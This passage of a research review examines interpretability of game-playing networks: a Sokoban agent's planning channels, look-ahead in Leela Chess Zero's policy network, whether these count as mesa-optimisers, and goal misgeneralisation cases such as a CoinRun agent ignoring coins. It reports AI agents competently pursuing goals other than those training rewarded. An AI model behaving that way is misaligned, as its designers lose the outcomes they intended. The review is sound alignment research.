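The random selection equalises the number of channels altered, because altering 59 might do more damage than altering 37, whatever they contain. With equal numbers, altering the path channels still did about four times as much damage. The network evidently stores most of its plan in them, although the 10.5% drop suggests that the other channels also carry something useful from one step to the next.

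The team also tried to change the agent's direction by editing the channels at 10,000 points in its play. They counted an edit as a success if the agent took any of the alternative moves. Taufeeque and colleagues used the same lenient measure in 2024 for their probes' best-case scores, so the two sets of results are comparable.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, pooled | 99.7% |
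| Next move, local | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe, box movement | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe, agent movement | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores for the next-move channels are not very surprising, because these channels are the last stage before the output. For boxes, editing the channels worked only slightly better than using the probe, and the margins of error overlap (86.3 ± 2.1 and 82.5 ± 2.5). The improvement was much larger for the agent's own movements, but the score is still low, probably because these channels affect the agent's move only when it isn't pushing a box, and the team included moves where it was.

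### Extending plans on larger boards

The DRC, which trained only on 10-by-10 boards, failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because the values in its path channels weaken as the kernels copy them from square to square. On a 40-by-40 board, the plan faded out after 10 to 15 squares.

The researchers multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2. With no further training, the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, as well as a 40-by-40 version of the level where they had observed backtracking. When they used 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the values on other squares changed chaotically. (The main text of the published paper gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and failure with 1.4.)

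Rough arithmetic suggests why the factor has to be about right. Suppose each copy keeps 80% of a value. After 15 squares, less than 4% is left. Multiplying by 1.2 means each copy keeps 96%, so 54% is left after the same distance. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 112%, so every value grows as it spreads, including values on bad routes that the network should erase. These percentages are invented, and the real network limits how large its values can get, but its plans also faded when the factor was too small, succeeded when it was moderate and became chaotic when it was too large. On much larger boards, the plan faded again even with the stronger weights.

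The researchers used this explanation to diagnose a failure and repair it, which is a practical success. The repair is weaker evidence about the plan extension kernels in particular, because it strengthened all the kernels that update the memory, and strengthening only those of the path channels didn't work as well. Something outside the path channels presumably helps sustain long plans.

### Gaps in the explanation

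The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap in this explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues call them heuristics and think the network uses them on harder levels. They are confident that these channels influence the agent only through the short-term path channels, but they don't know what most of the 21 do. They also can't explain what makes the network stop working on one box and switch to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also make it take a different route for no apparent reason.

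The clean patterns for extending a route come from averaging over many kernels. Many individual kernels show the pattern too, but most don't. The researchers also largely ignored one part of the memory, which the network carries between steps separately from the channels described here. Replacing that part with its average value lowered performance by 21%.

Some of the mechanisms have only been shown on a few levels. The team used specially built levels to show how two equal routes compete and why the network prefers shorter routes. Those experiments show that the network can work this way, but not how much each mechanism contributes to its success on ordinary levels.

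The detailed work all concerns one trained network. The published version also checks four others less closely, each trained from a different random starting point, and finds the winner-takes-all mechanism in most or all of them. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They trained Sokoban agents with a related design that runs through its layers only once per move, and used Bush and colleagues' type of probe to read each agent's planned path. An agent with four layers had the more complete plan at first, but one with two layers caught up over the next few moves and played almost equally well. This fits the idea that plans grow by copying values between neighbouring squares, because an agent with fewer layers should then need more moves to draw the same route. But Anokhin and colleagues didn't examine the kernels,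 and other gradual processes could produce the same result.

### Why this network is unusually easy to read

The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers can place a channel's map over a level and compare the two. Moves in Sokoban are also local. A push to the right always moves a box one square to the right, which a small kernel can represent. The network applies the same kernel at every square, so once researchers understand how it works at one square, they don't have to work it out again for the others.

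*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier project, from 2023, at FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the Sokoban study. The researcher took a network that had learned to mark the path through 9-by-9 mazes, ran it on a 33-by-33 maze and plotted its output after every round. Positive values spread from the start and the goal, and negative values spread from the dead ends. Once all but one of the paths into a junction had filled with negative values, the junction did too. The plots alone suggested the algorithm, although the post reports no interventions to confirm it. Every intermediate plot was informative because training had required the network to have a usable answer whenever it stopped. The problem was also easier than Sokoban, because each maze had only one path between any two points and the network never had to choose between two good routes.

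The layout helped in the Sokoban study, but it wasn't enough on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues tried several popular tools, including sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features, and automated methods for finding the important connections. None of them worked well on this network, and the team made progress by looking through the channels and kernels themselves.

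## Does a chess network look ahead, and does that decide its move?

Leela Chess Zero, a freely available chess engine, uses a network about 85 times larger than the Sokoban agent's, and its developers built it to win games rather than for research. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reported that this network sometimes looks ahead, meaning it uses information about later moves to choose the current one. Later work found that the network can work out a winning move and then play a different one.

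### A network trained to predict a search

In normal play, the engine combines its network with a hand-written search program, which explores possible continuations using Monte Carlo tree search. The network suggests moves to explore and estimates who will win from each position. Jenner and colleagues switched off the search program and studied mainly the policy network, which takes a position and gives every legal move a probability. A bot that used only a Leela policy network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

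The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a reported 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, much as a language model treats a word or part of a word. Each layer holds 768 numbers for every square and has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes an attention entry, a number that sets how much information one square receives from the other. Each head has 4,096 entries, so the whole network has about 1.5 million.

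The network's final step scores each move using only the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. The network runs through its 15 layers only once per move and, unlike the Sokoban agent, can't carry a half-finished plan over to the next move, so any look-ahead has to fit into those layers.

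Leela's developers train the policy network to match the results of the engine's own search. If 600 of the search's 800 visits from a position begin with the same knight move, the training target for that move is 75%. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network. Its look-ahead may therefore be a compressed copy of a hand-written search, so it provides weaker evidence than the Sokoban agent does that training can produce a planner from reward alone. But the target contains only the final percentages, not the lines of play the search explored, so the network could in principle have learned to predict those percentages with a huge collection of heuristics instead of by looking ahead.

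### Evidence from future squares

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a listed best continuation. They count each player's turn as one move, so the opponent's reply is the second move and the player's next turn is the third. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the knight doesn't land there.

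To exclude easy puzzles, the researchers used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They dropped a puzzle if this network gave more than a 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the solution. They also dropped puzzles where Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, because then they wouldn't have known which line of play to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there.

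For each puzzle, the team then made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that spoiled the winning move according to Leela's output but hardly affected the weak network's. Next they used activation patching: they ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its activations with those from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move.

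In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. As expected, the square where the board was different and the square where the first move lands also matter. Among the remaining 61 squares, patching the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

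One attention head, L12H12, seems to carry information about a later move back to the current decision. Its attention pattern often has a large entry that passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When the researchers set that entry to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the entry mattered less, so it can't be the network's only route for such information.

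Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. The researchers found 78 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks. If the third move was a knight move, they blocked the knight heads from passing information out of its landing square, except back to the square it came from. The network could still represent the move but was less able to use its consequences. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

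Finally, the team trained a simple probe to predict where the third move would land, given the landing square of the first. When applied after layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The choice of puzzles made prediction easier, since each had one clear continuation and Leela had solved them all.

These results don't completely rule out pattern recognition. A commenter on Erik Jenner's blog post of the same title suggested that Leela recognises patterns several moves long. For example, it might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. Such a pattern would also depend on information about h4, so patching that square would damage it too. The piece-movement heads are harder to explain this way, because they suggest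 that the network applies general knowledge of how pieces move to a particular future position. But a rich enough set of patterns could also use that knowledge, and look-ahead and pattern recognition may differ only in degree.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the same network with longer puzzles. A probe found traces of moves up to the seventh, the player's fourth turn. Its accuracy for the seventh move was low but above that of a probe on a random network, and Cruz thinks this is close to the network's limit.

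Cruz sorted the puzzles by where successive moves land. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in a typical sacrifice. In a "123" puzzle, all three land on different squares. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles, but no single head had a strong effect in 123 puzzles. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in longer lines without checkmate. The network therefore seems to use several specialised mechanisms. Jenner and colleagues had already found weaker effects when the opponent's reply landed on a different square, so their averages depend heavily on how many puzzles contain sacrifices.

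Some of these mechanisms are still fairly general. L12H12 appeared to respond to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurred in moves one to three or in moves three to five. Applying one procedure repeatedly along a line would naturally produce this result, but a pattern detector could also apply the same pattern at different depths. Cruz says the experiments can't establish whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

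Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. In his post, Jenner describes how it might look ahead without comparing them. It could consider one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, use a heuristic to pick a safe move instead.

Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Each first move was followed by its own third move. Patching the square where one line's third move lands often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. For example, if a rook's arrival on h4 is the reason for playing line A, disrupting the information there should favour line B. This is the best evidence that the consequences of more than one line affect Leela's choice. But Cruz chose positions with two nearly equal options, and the experiment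 doesn't show how the network generates lines or whether it scores them all in the same way. Those details matter for deciding whether this is search and whether Leela is a mesa-optimiser.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

Both studies mainly examined puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied its failures. They used the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after a particular layer. In effect, they switched off the later layers except for their rescaling steps, then passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves.

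The choices generally improved from layer to layer. In one puzzle the network solved, it first favoured queen moves, then greedy captures, then checks, then a rook manoeuvre, and only at the end the correct knight sacrifice. In a tournament between the layers, the choices after the second-to-last layer earned a rating of 1670, and those of the full network 2268. A player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score only about 3% of the points, so the last layer greatly improves play.

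Yet in some puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles. They required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves had been made, so it could clearly find the rest of the solution.

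In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, and the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, then demoted it. It is unlikely that so many of these solutions were lucky guesses that lasted until the final step. Some will be right by luck, though, because a researcher reads a separate choice from each layer. The network also wasn't trained to give usable answers part-way through, unlike the maze network, which had to have an answer ready whenever it stopped.

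### A missed mate in two

One forgotten puzzle is a mate in two, where the player makes the right first move, the opponent replies, and the player gives checkmate. An intermediate layer ranks the right first move highest, but the full network gives it a probability of 5.8% and plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether even this small probability came from look-ahead. They zeroed the single entry in L12H12 that passes information from the square where the mating move lands to the square where the first move lands. The probability fell to 1.0%.

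The fall of 4.8 percentage points is a sixfold reduction in the odds of playing the move, from roughly 1:16 to 1:99, or a drop of 1.79 in log odds. The same drop would take a move from 50% to 14%, so the effect is about as large as in the striking cases among solved puzzles. The network was evidently using information about the coming checkmate, which raised the right move's probability, but not enough for the network to choose it.

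The look-ahead mechanism also worked in forgotten puzzles more generally. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the L12H12 entry lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, as in the solved ones. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. However, probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

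The team tested how often this entry is decisive on forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the entry removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them, so look-ahead produced at least some of the overridden solutions. In the other puzzles, the network may have carried the same information by other routes, or it may have favoured the move for simpler reasons.

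Someone who knew only about this mechanism would have predicted that Leela plays the mate. A planner inside a network may be active and correct without determining what the network does, because other parts of the network also influence the output. To predict behaviour, researchers have to trace the planner's result through to the output and find out what counteracts it. In the Sokoban experiments, changing a box's planned route usually changed the agent's moves, which is evidence that the plan influences behaviour in that network, but researchers can't assume the same of other networks.

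### A preference for safe play

Most of the solutions that Leela discards involve a sacrifice (87.3% of the forgotten set), and most of the correct first moves are checks or captures. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers had learned to prefer safety, which is sensible in ordinary games because giving away a queen is usually a mistake.

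Researchers measured what each layer of Leela prefers using hand-written formulas from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, which rate features of a position such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they multiplied the probability it gives each legal move by the change that move makes to a feature, then added up the results. Suppose a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 40. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2. If a later layer gives the same moves 90% and 10%, its preference is 14. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the later layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

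This trend could have accompanied the override without causing it, so the team steered the network against it. Using positions from ordinary games, they calculated which direction in the activations made the full network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed layer 13 the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random directions, tested the same way on a general set of puzzles, helped much less.

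On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the 71.7% shouldn't be read as the share of puzzles where steering only uncovered a finished solution. Steering evidently makes the network more aggressive in general, which tends to help in puzzles that reward sacrifices. It led to 519 new successes, but also to 129 failures on puzzles the network had previously solved. These figures imply that roughly 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, so forgetting is much rarer in a broad collection than the larger set might suggest.

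Still, the steering worked considerably better where a solution had already appeared, which supports the idea that a preference for safety was suppressing it. Someone who had tested only Leela's moves would have concluded that it couldn't find these wins. A network may give a wrong answer even when part of it has computed the right one, because another part may outweigh it. Tests of behaviour can therefore underestimate what a system could do if its weights or activations were changed, or in situations that weaken the competing preference.

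### Did training ask for the wrong move?

Leela's base objective is to match a search, not to solve puzzles, so discarding these moves would have served that objective if the search discarded them too. Sandmann and colleagues checked by running the training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favoured the correct move almost completely.

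The search can find a move that the network considers unlikely because it revises its opinion as it goes. At each step, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T/(1 + N)

where Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits it has had, T is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. A quiet move with a P of 60% has had 90 visits and an average result of 0.1, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its score is about 0.23. A sacrifice with a P of only 5% has had 4 visits, but they went very well, with an average of 0.9. Its score is 1.1, so the next visit goes to the sacrifice.

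The policy network can't revise its choice in this way. When the team ran the network on the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen, it gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. This test is easier than the original puzzle because the first move has already been made. In normal play, the engine's search can make the same comparison and usually recovers the solution if it runs for long enough. The search would be shorter on forgotten puzzles if it used move suggestions from the second-to-last layer, but the last layer helps on solved puzzles.

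The override is therefore the network's failure to meet its base objective, not a flaw in the objective. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in training. A preference for safety would have improved the network's predictions in most of the positions that did occur, and sacrifices would have been too rare for training to correct it much. The team studied the finished network and did not observe the preference developing, so this is only a possible explanation of how it arose.

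Sandmann and colleagues also can't say exactly how the network implements the preference. The Stockfish formulas are human-written stand-ins for whatever features Leela uses, and they rate a position after only one move. The team found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal experiments on just one. That network used an older arrangement of transformer layers that most language models have since abandoned, and no Leela network with the newer arrangement exists for comparison. The team therefore can't tell whether such overrides come from chess, from this design or from something more general about how neural networks combine what they compute.

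## Are these game players mesa-optimisers?

The boldest claim in this research comes from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, in which the FAR.AI team concludes that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and offers its own Sokoban agent as the example. All four members of that team had also worked on the earlier probing paper, which reported that the same network probably didn't search at all. The later work found much that the earlier work had missed, but whether this is enough to show that the network is a mesa-optimiser depends mainly on what it means for a network to represent an objective.

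### The earlier negative finding

In the May 2025 revision of their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reported that the network doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the one with the highest value. They labelled this finding "low confidence". They found no sign that the network held two plans at once or had any way of comparing them. In one level, it first planned to push the fourth box down and to the right and later abandoned that plan, but a network that keeps repairing a single plan would do that too.

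Two tests had negative results. The team trained a probe to read off a value for each plan, but the probe failed. They also compared the network with A*, a standard search program. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached and next explores from the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far plus estimated steps remaining. The number of positions it explores is a rough measure of how much searching a level needs. If the network searched in a similar way, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A* explored more positions, but the two numbers weren't correlated.

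The comparison with A* is weak evidence against search in general. A* explores one position at a time, while the Sokoban network updates every square at once. A* might explore thousands of arrangements in an open room with scattered boxes, but only a few dozen in a level with a single long corridor. A network that extends all its routes in parallel could finish the room quickly and take much longer over the corridor, because a route can grow only so many squares per step. Taufeeque and colleagues did find that levels needing more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions, as parallel route-building would predict. They allowed that the network might be searching with a different heuristic, and said that the rest of their evidence fitted either view.

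They also used a stricter idea of search than the 2019 definition of an optimiser does, one centred on explicitly representing competing plans and choosing between them. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimiser, although it holds only one setting of the parameters at a time and keeps improving it. A network that repeatedly improved a single plan against an internal objective could therefore be a mesa-optimiser even if the negative finding was correct.

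Bush and colleagues make a more modest claim, which the negative finding hardly weakens. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually say that an agent plans if it consults an explicit model of its environment to pick the action with the best long-term results. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict the consequences of its plans in some way, with or without an explicit model. If the agent avoids bad plans or improves them, they take that as evidence that it evaluates plans. An agent could meet this standard by considering one plan at a time and repairing it without following a single objective, so it could plan without being a mesa-optimiser.

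### Several options and a choice between them

The analysis of the weights found the two things that the probes had not. On the level with two equally good routes, the network represented both at once, and the winner-takes-all mechanism selected one.

The alternatives are only routes for one box, whereas solving a level means moving four boxes in a workable order. Nobody has shown the network comparing two complete solutions. That needn't disqualify it, since Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search allows partial plans, and many search programs also compare incomplete solutions.

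A mesa-optimiser also has to come from training, and here the record is unusually clear. The team went through saved copies of the network and measured how strongly each direction's channels reinforced themselves (s) and how they affected the channels for other directions (c, which is negative if they suppress them). They combined the two in a score:

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

The score is 1 if directions reinforce themselves and suppress each other, and −1 if they do the reverse. It began near −1 and reached 1 after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. By the end of training, s was about 0.5 and c about −0.2, which gives a score of 0.7/0.7 = 1. Most of the benefit from thinking steps had appeared by 70 million training steps, so the ability to choose between routes developed at about the time the network began to gain from extra computation.

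Choosing among options isn't enough to make a system an optimiser, however. An image classifier scores each of a thousand labels and outputs the one with the highest score. Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers in general don't perform optimisation, and a definition that included them would be of little use. The difference is presumably that a classifier chooses from a fixed list, whereas a search program constructs options for the case in front of it and judges them by where they lead. The Sokoban network constructs its routes afresh for each level and weakens those that run into walls, so in this respect it is much closer to a search program than to a classifier.

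### Does anything in the network represent an objective?

In an appendix, the team lists four components that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for deciding what to explore next, and a value function for choosing a plan at the end. They have the most trouble finding the value function in the network.

They compare the path channels to a Q function, which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. A high value for "right" at a square works somewhat like a high estimate for pushing the box right from there. Changing these values also changes the network's plan, as the backtracking experiment showed.

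But no part of the network seems to take a finished route and return a score. The network uses the same numbers to draw a route and to determine how strongly it competes, so a route's strength depends partly on how the network happened to draw it. The earlier probe for plan values may have failed because the network never calculates them. The network does output an estimate of future reward, but that estimate helps with training and doesn't select moves during play.

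Hubinger and colleagues' wording can support either answer. They call a system an optimiser only if its objective function is "explicitly represented within the system", and it is doubtful at best that the Sokoban network meets this condition. But they also say that the mesa-objective is whatever criterion the mesa-optimiser uses to select between outputs, and the network does have such a criterion, because the strongest direction determines its move. In the slides for their conference talk, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a mesa-optimiser even more loosely, as an AI that optimises a goal and is itself the product of an optimiser, and they call the network a "concrete example". That is reasonable under their definition, but anyone who requires an explicit objective will want more evidence than a loose analogy with a value function.

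### A different objective, or the same one by other means?

The team says the learned value function differs from the one the training reward implies, but harmlessly. Suppose one box remains and the agent can push it to the last target in either 7 or 13 pushes, with no extra walking. The final push earns 11 points and every step loses 0.1, so the routes are worth 10.3 and 9.7 points, ignoring discounting. A value function that matched the reward would rate the shorter route 0.6 points higher. The path channels don't contain this difference, but the network still usually takes the shorter route because that route usually connects first.

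One reason to call this the same objective is that search programs often work this way. Breadth-first search explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on. The first route to reach the goal must be a shortest one, although the program never adds up a route's length or compares it with another's. The program favours short routes through the order in which it explores, and the Sokoban network may favour them through the speed at which its routes grow.

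On this reading, the network's choice of a 13-square route over a 7-square one is weak evidence about its goal, because the researchers had planted both unfinished routes in its memory. A breadth-first search would also go wrong if someone altered its records so that a long route and a short one were equally close to completion.

The case for saying that the Sokoban network has a different objective starts with its routes. Breadth-first search finds a shortest route on every map of this kind, but the network doesn't. Its kernels pass on more activation in straight lines than around corners, so if a level had a winding route of 12 squares and a much straighter one of 14, the network could choose the straighter one and lose 0.2 points. The team interpreted its experiment as showing that the network values a valid plan that is close to completion over a short one. On this reading, the network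 would be pseudo-aligned in the 2019 vocabulary.

We could test these readings by checking what the network does when it has completed a long route and a shorter one becomes available. It should switch if its objective is to find short routes, even if it finds them imperfectly, and keep the long route if its objective is to find any valid route and it merely tends to find short ones first. The existing evidence is mixed. The winner-takes-all mechanism strengthens a completed route and erases competing ones, which suggests the network would keep the long route. But when Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent onto a worse route and then stopped interfering, it often returned to a better one. That result is hard to interpret, because they had altered only a few squares and the better route may still have been in the network's memory.

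There may be no single answer. We can describe the Sokoban network as seeking any valid route with a procedure that favours short ones, or as seeking short routes with a procedure that sometimes misses them. Both descriptions fit its ordinary play. A conventional planner has a scoring rule that a programmer can identify and replace, so its goal is clearly separate from its method. Nothing in training encouraged the Sokoban network to separate the two.

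On either reading, the gap is a poor example of the inner alignment problem, because the agent pushes boxes onto targets by fairly short routes, which is what its training rewarded. Even if the network is a mesa-optimiser with its own objective, this experiment doesn't show it competently pursuing something its designers would object to.

### Finding a path by filling in dead ends

Some simpler networks help test the limits of the definition. For example, the maze network from FAR.AI's 2023 project appeared to fill in dead ends until only the path was left.

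The researcher who studied this network thought it was technically a learned optimiser, since it can connect any two points in a maze, but that its range of possible goals was too narrow to make it much use for studying more capable systems. There is a good argument that it isn't an optimiser at all. It never needs to represent two complete paths or compare them, and these mazes only ever have one path to find. If a maze contained a loop that created two routes to the goal, filling dead ends would leave both routes open and provide no way to choose between them. The Sokoban network has a mechanism for that situation, which is a good reason to treat the two networks differently.

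Yet the line between search and a good procedure for avoiding search is not sharp. Both algorithms spread positive values from the ends of a route and negative values back from obstacles. If the maze network merely applies a clever rule, then much of what the Sokoban network does is also applying a clever rule, with a competition added where routes conflict.

### Fitting a line while reading

According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers perform linear regression on the examples in their input, and are therefore mesa-optimisers for the regression loss. The FAR.AI team replies that this isn't agentic behaviour.

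A small calculation shows what such a network might be doing. Its input contains two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a 3, and it has to predict the number that goes with the 3. Assume it looks for a multiplier w so that w times the first number gives the second. It starts with w = 0 and applies the update

w → w + 0.1 × the sum of x(y − wx) over the pairs

which is a step of gradient descent on the squared error.

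| Step | w | Squared error on the pairs | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.31 | 5.25 |

The prediction approaches 6, the right answer. If each step takes place in one layer of the network, the network is running an optimisation procedure while its own parameters stay fixed. This fits the 2019 definition quite well. The options are values of w, and the procedure improves them by a clear standard, the error, although it uses only the slope of the error and doesn't need to calculate the error itself.

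A network could also calculate w = 2 without trying other values first, by dividing the sum of xy (10) by the sum of x² (5). A long run of gradient descent would give the same output, so predictions alone wouldn't show whether the network was an optimiser.

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this. They cited earlier work in which recurrent networks learned optimisation algorithms, and they distinguished mesa-optimisation from what they called meta-optimisation, where optimising is itself the task. A network trained only on line-fitting problems is closer to meta-optimisation, which they set aside. A network that learned to fit lines because this helped it predict some other kind of sequence would match their concept better.

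*MesaNet* (von Oswald, 2026) describes a network that performs better by using extra computation at run time to solve a sequence of optimisation problems internally. If designers specify those problems, they know what the internal procedure is for, which leaves much less room for a hidden objective.

The word "agentic" in the FAR.AI claim is therefore important. The argument about loss of control requires a network that searches over actions, as the Sokoban network does when it searches over sequences of moves and then carries one out. The line-fitting network arguably has the clearer objective, but it searches over ways of describing its input, and nothing in its objective refers to what happens in the world after it answers.

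### The networks compared

| Network | Several options | Evaluation | Selection | Represented objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Yes, routes for a single box | Partly: obstacles weaken a route, but length has no score | Yes, the strongest direction suppresses the others | Disputed |
| Leela's policy network | Two lines of play in some positions | Later moves count, but nobody has found a common score | Yes, though other preferences can override the better line | Not found |
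| Maze network | Branches, but not whole paths | Only whether a branch is a dead end | By elimination | At most "connect these two squares" |
| Transformer fitting a line | Yes, if it improves its answer in steps | Error on the examples | Yes, it keeps the improved fit | Yes, but only about fitting the input |

The Sokoban agent is the strongest candidate for a mesa-optimiser among the three game and maze players. It builds competing routes for the level it is playing, and researchers can identify the connections that choose between them. Calling it a very simple mesa-optimiser is fair if a criterion built into its weights counts as an objective. But the FAR.AI team's view that the agent settles the question is too strong, because the 2019 definition requires an explicit objective and Hubinger and colleagues admitted that they had no precise definition of "optimiser".

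### Is search the wrong thing to look for?

Whether these networks are mesa-optimisers might seem unimportant, because a system that competently steers events towards a bad outcome does the same harm whether it compares plans or applies many heuristics. Trained networks may also be too untidy to contain a distinct search procedure with a distinct objective. The same is quite possibly true of human brains, yet people still pursue goals. On this view, researchers should study how a system behaves across many situations, including unfamiliar ones, rather than the details of its algorithm.

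This approach would measure what Hubinger and colleagues call a system's behavioural objective. This is the objective the system appears to optimise, or more exactly the one that a perfect method for inferring goals from behaviour would recover. They point out that such an objective is too easy to find, since even a bottle cap has one, namely to do whatever a bottle cap does, and we learn nothing from knowing it. We can learn about a system's goals from its behaviour only if a fairly simple goal explains a wide range of that behaviour.

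They argue for looking inside a system because observers who have seen it only in familiar situations may have inferred the wrong goal. If the system computes its actions from an internal objective, it should keep pursuing that objective in new situations. The Sokoban research provides a small example. Someone who had watched the agent play thousands of ordinary levels would probably have said it prefers the shortest route. The FAR.AI team knew that it prefers whichever route connects first, and used this to construct the case in which it took the longer one. They also worked out why it failed on large boards and got it to solve some of them by strengthening its weights.

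However, both successes came from knowing the details of the algorithm, and the label "mesa-optimiser" did not help with either. An observer who knew only that the network searches for ways to get boxes onto targets would have wrongly predicted both short routes and success on large boards.

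## Can looking inside a network reveal the goal it pursues?

The Sokoban agent's route choices don't quite match its training reward, but the agent still does what its designers wanted. Other game-playing agents have learned goals that were plainly wrong, so they are a better test of whether researchers can identify a network's goal and whether looking inside the network helps.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

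CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the agent uses them to pursue a goal other than the one training rewarded.

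The same team produced similar failures in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

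In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found the problem in a wider range of systems. One agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert bot. The team then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing points, although it could observe its losses. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck scored higher than competently following the wrong bot, because an agent that does nothing scores about zero.

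One of their examples involved no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

### When the wrong goal survives training

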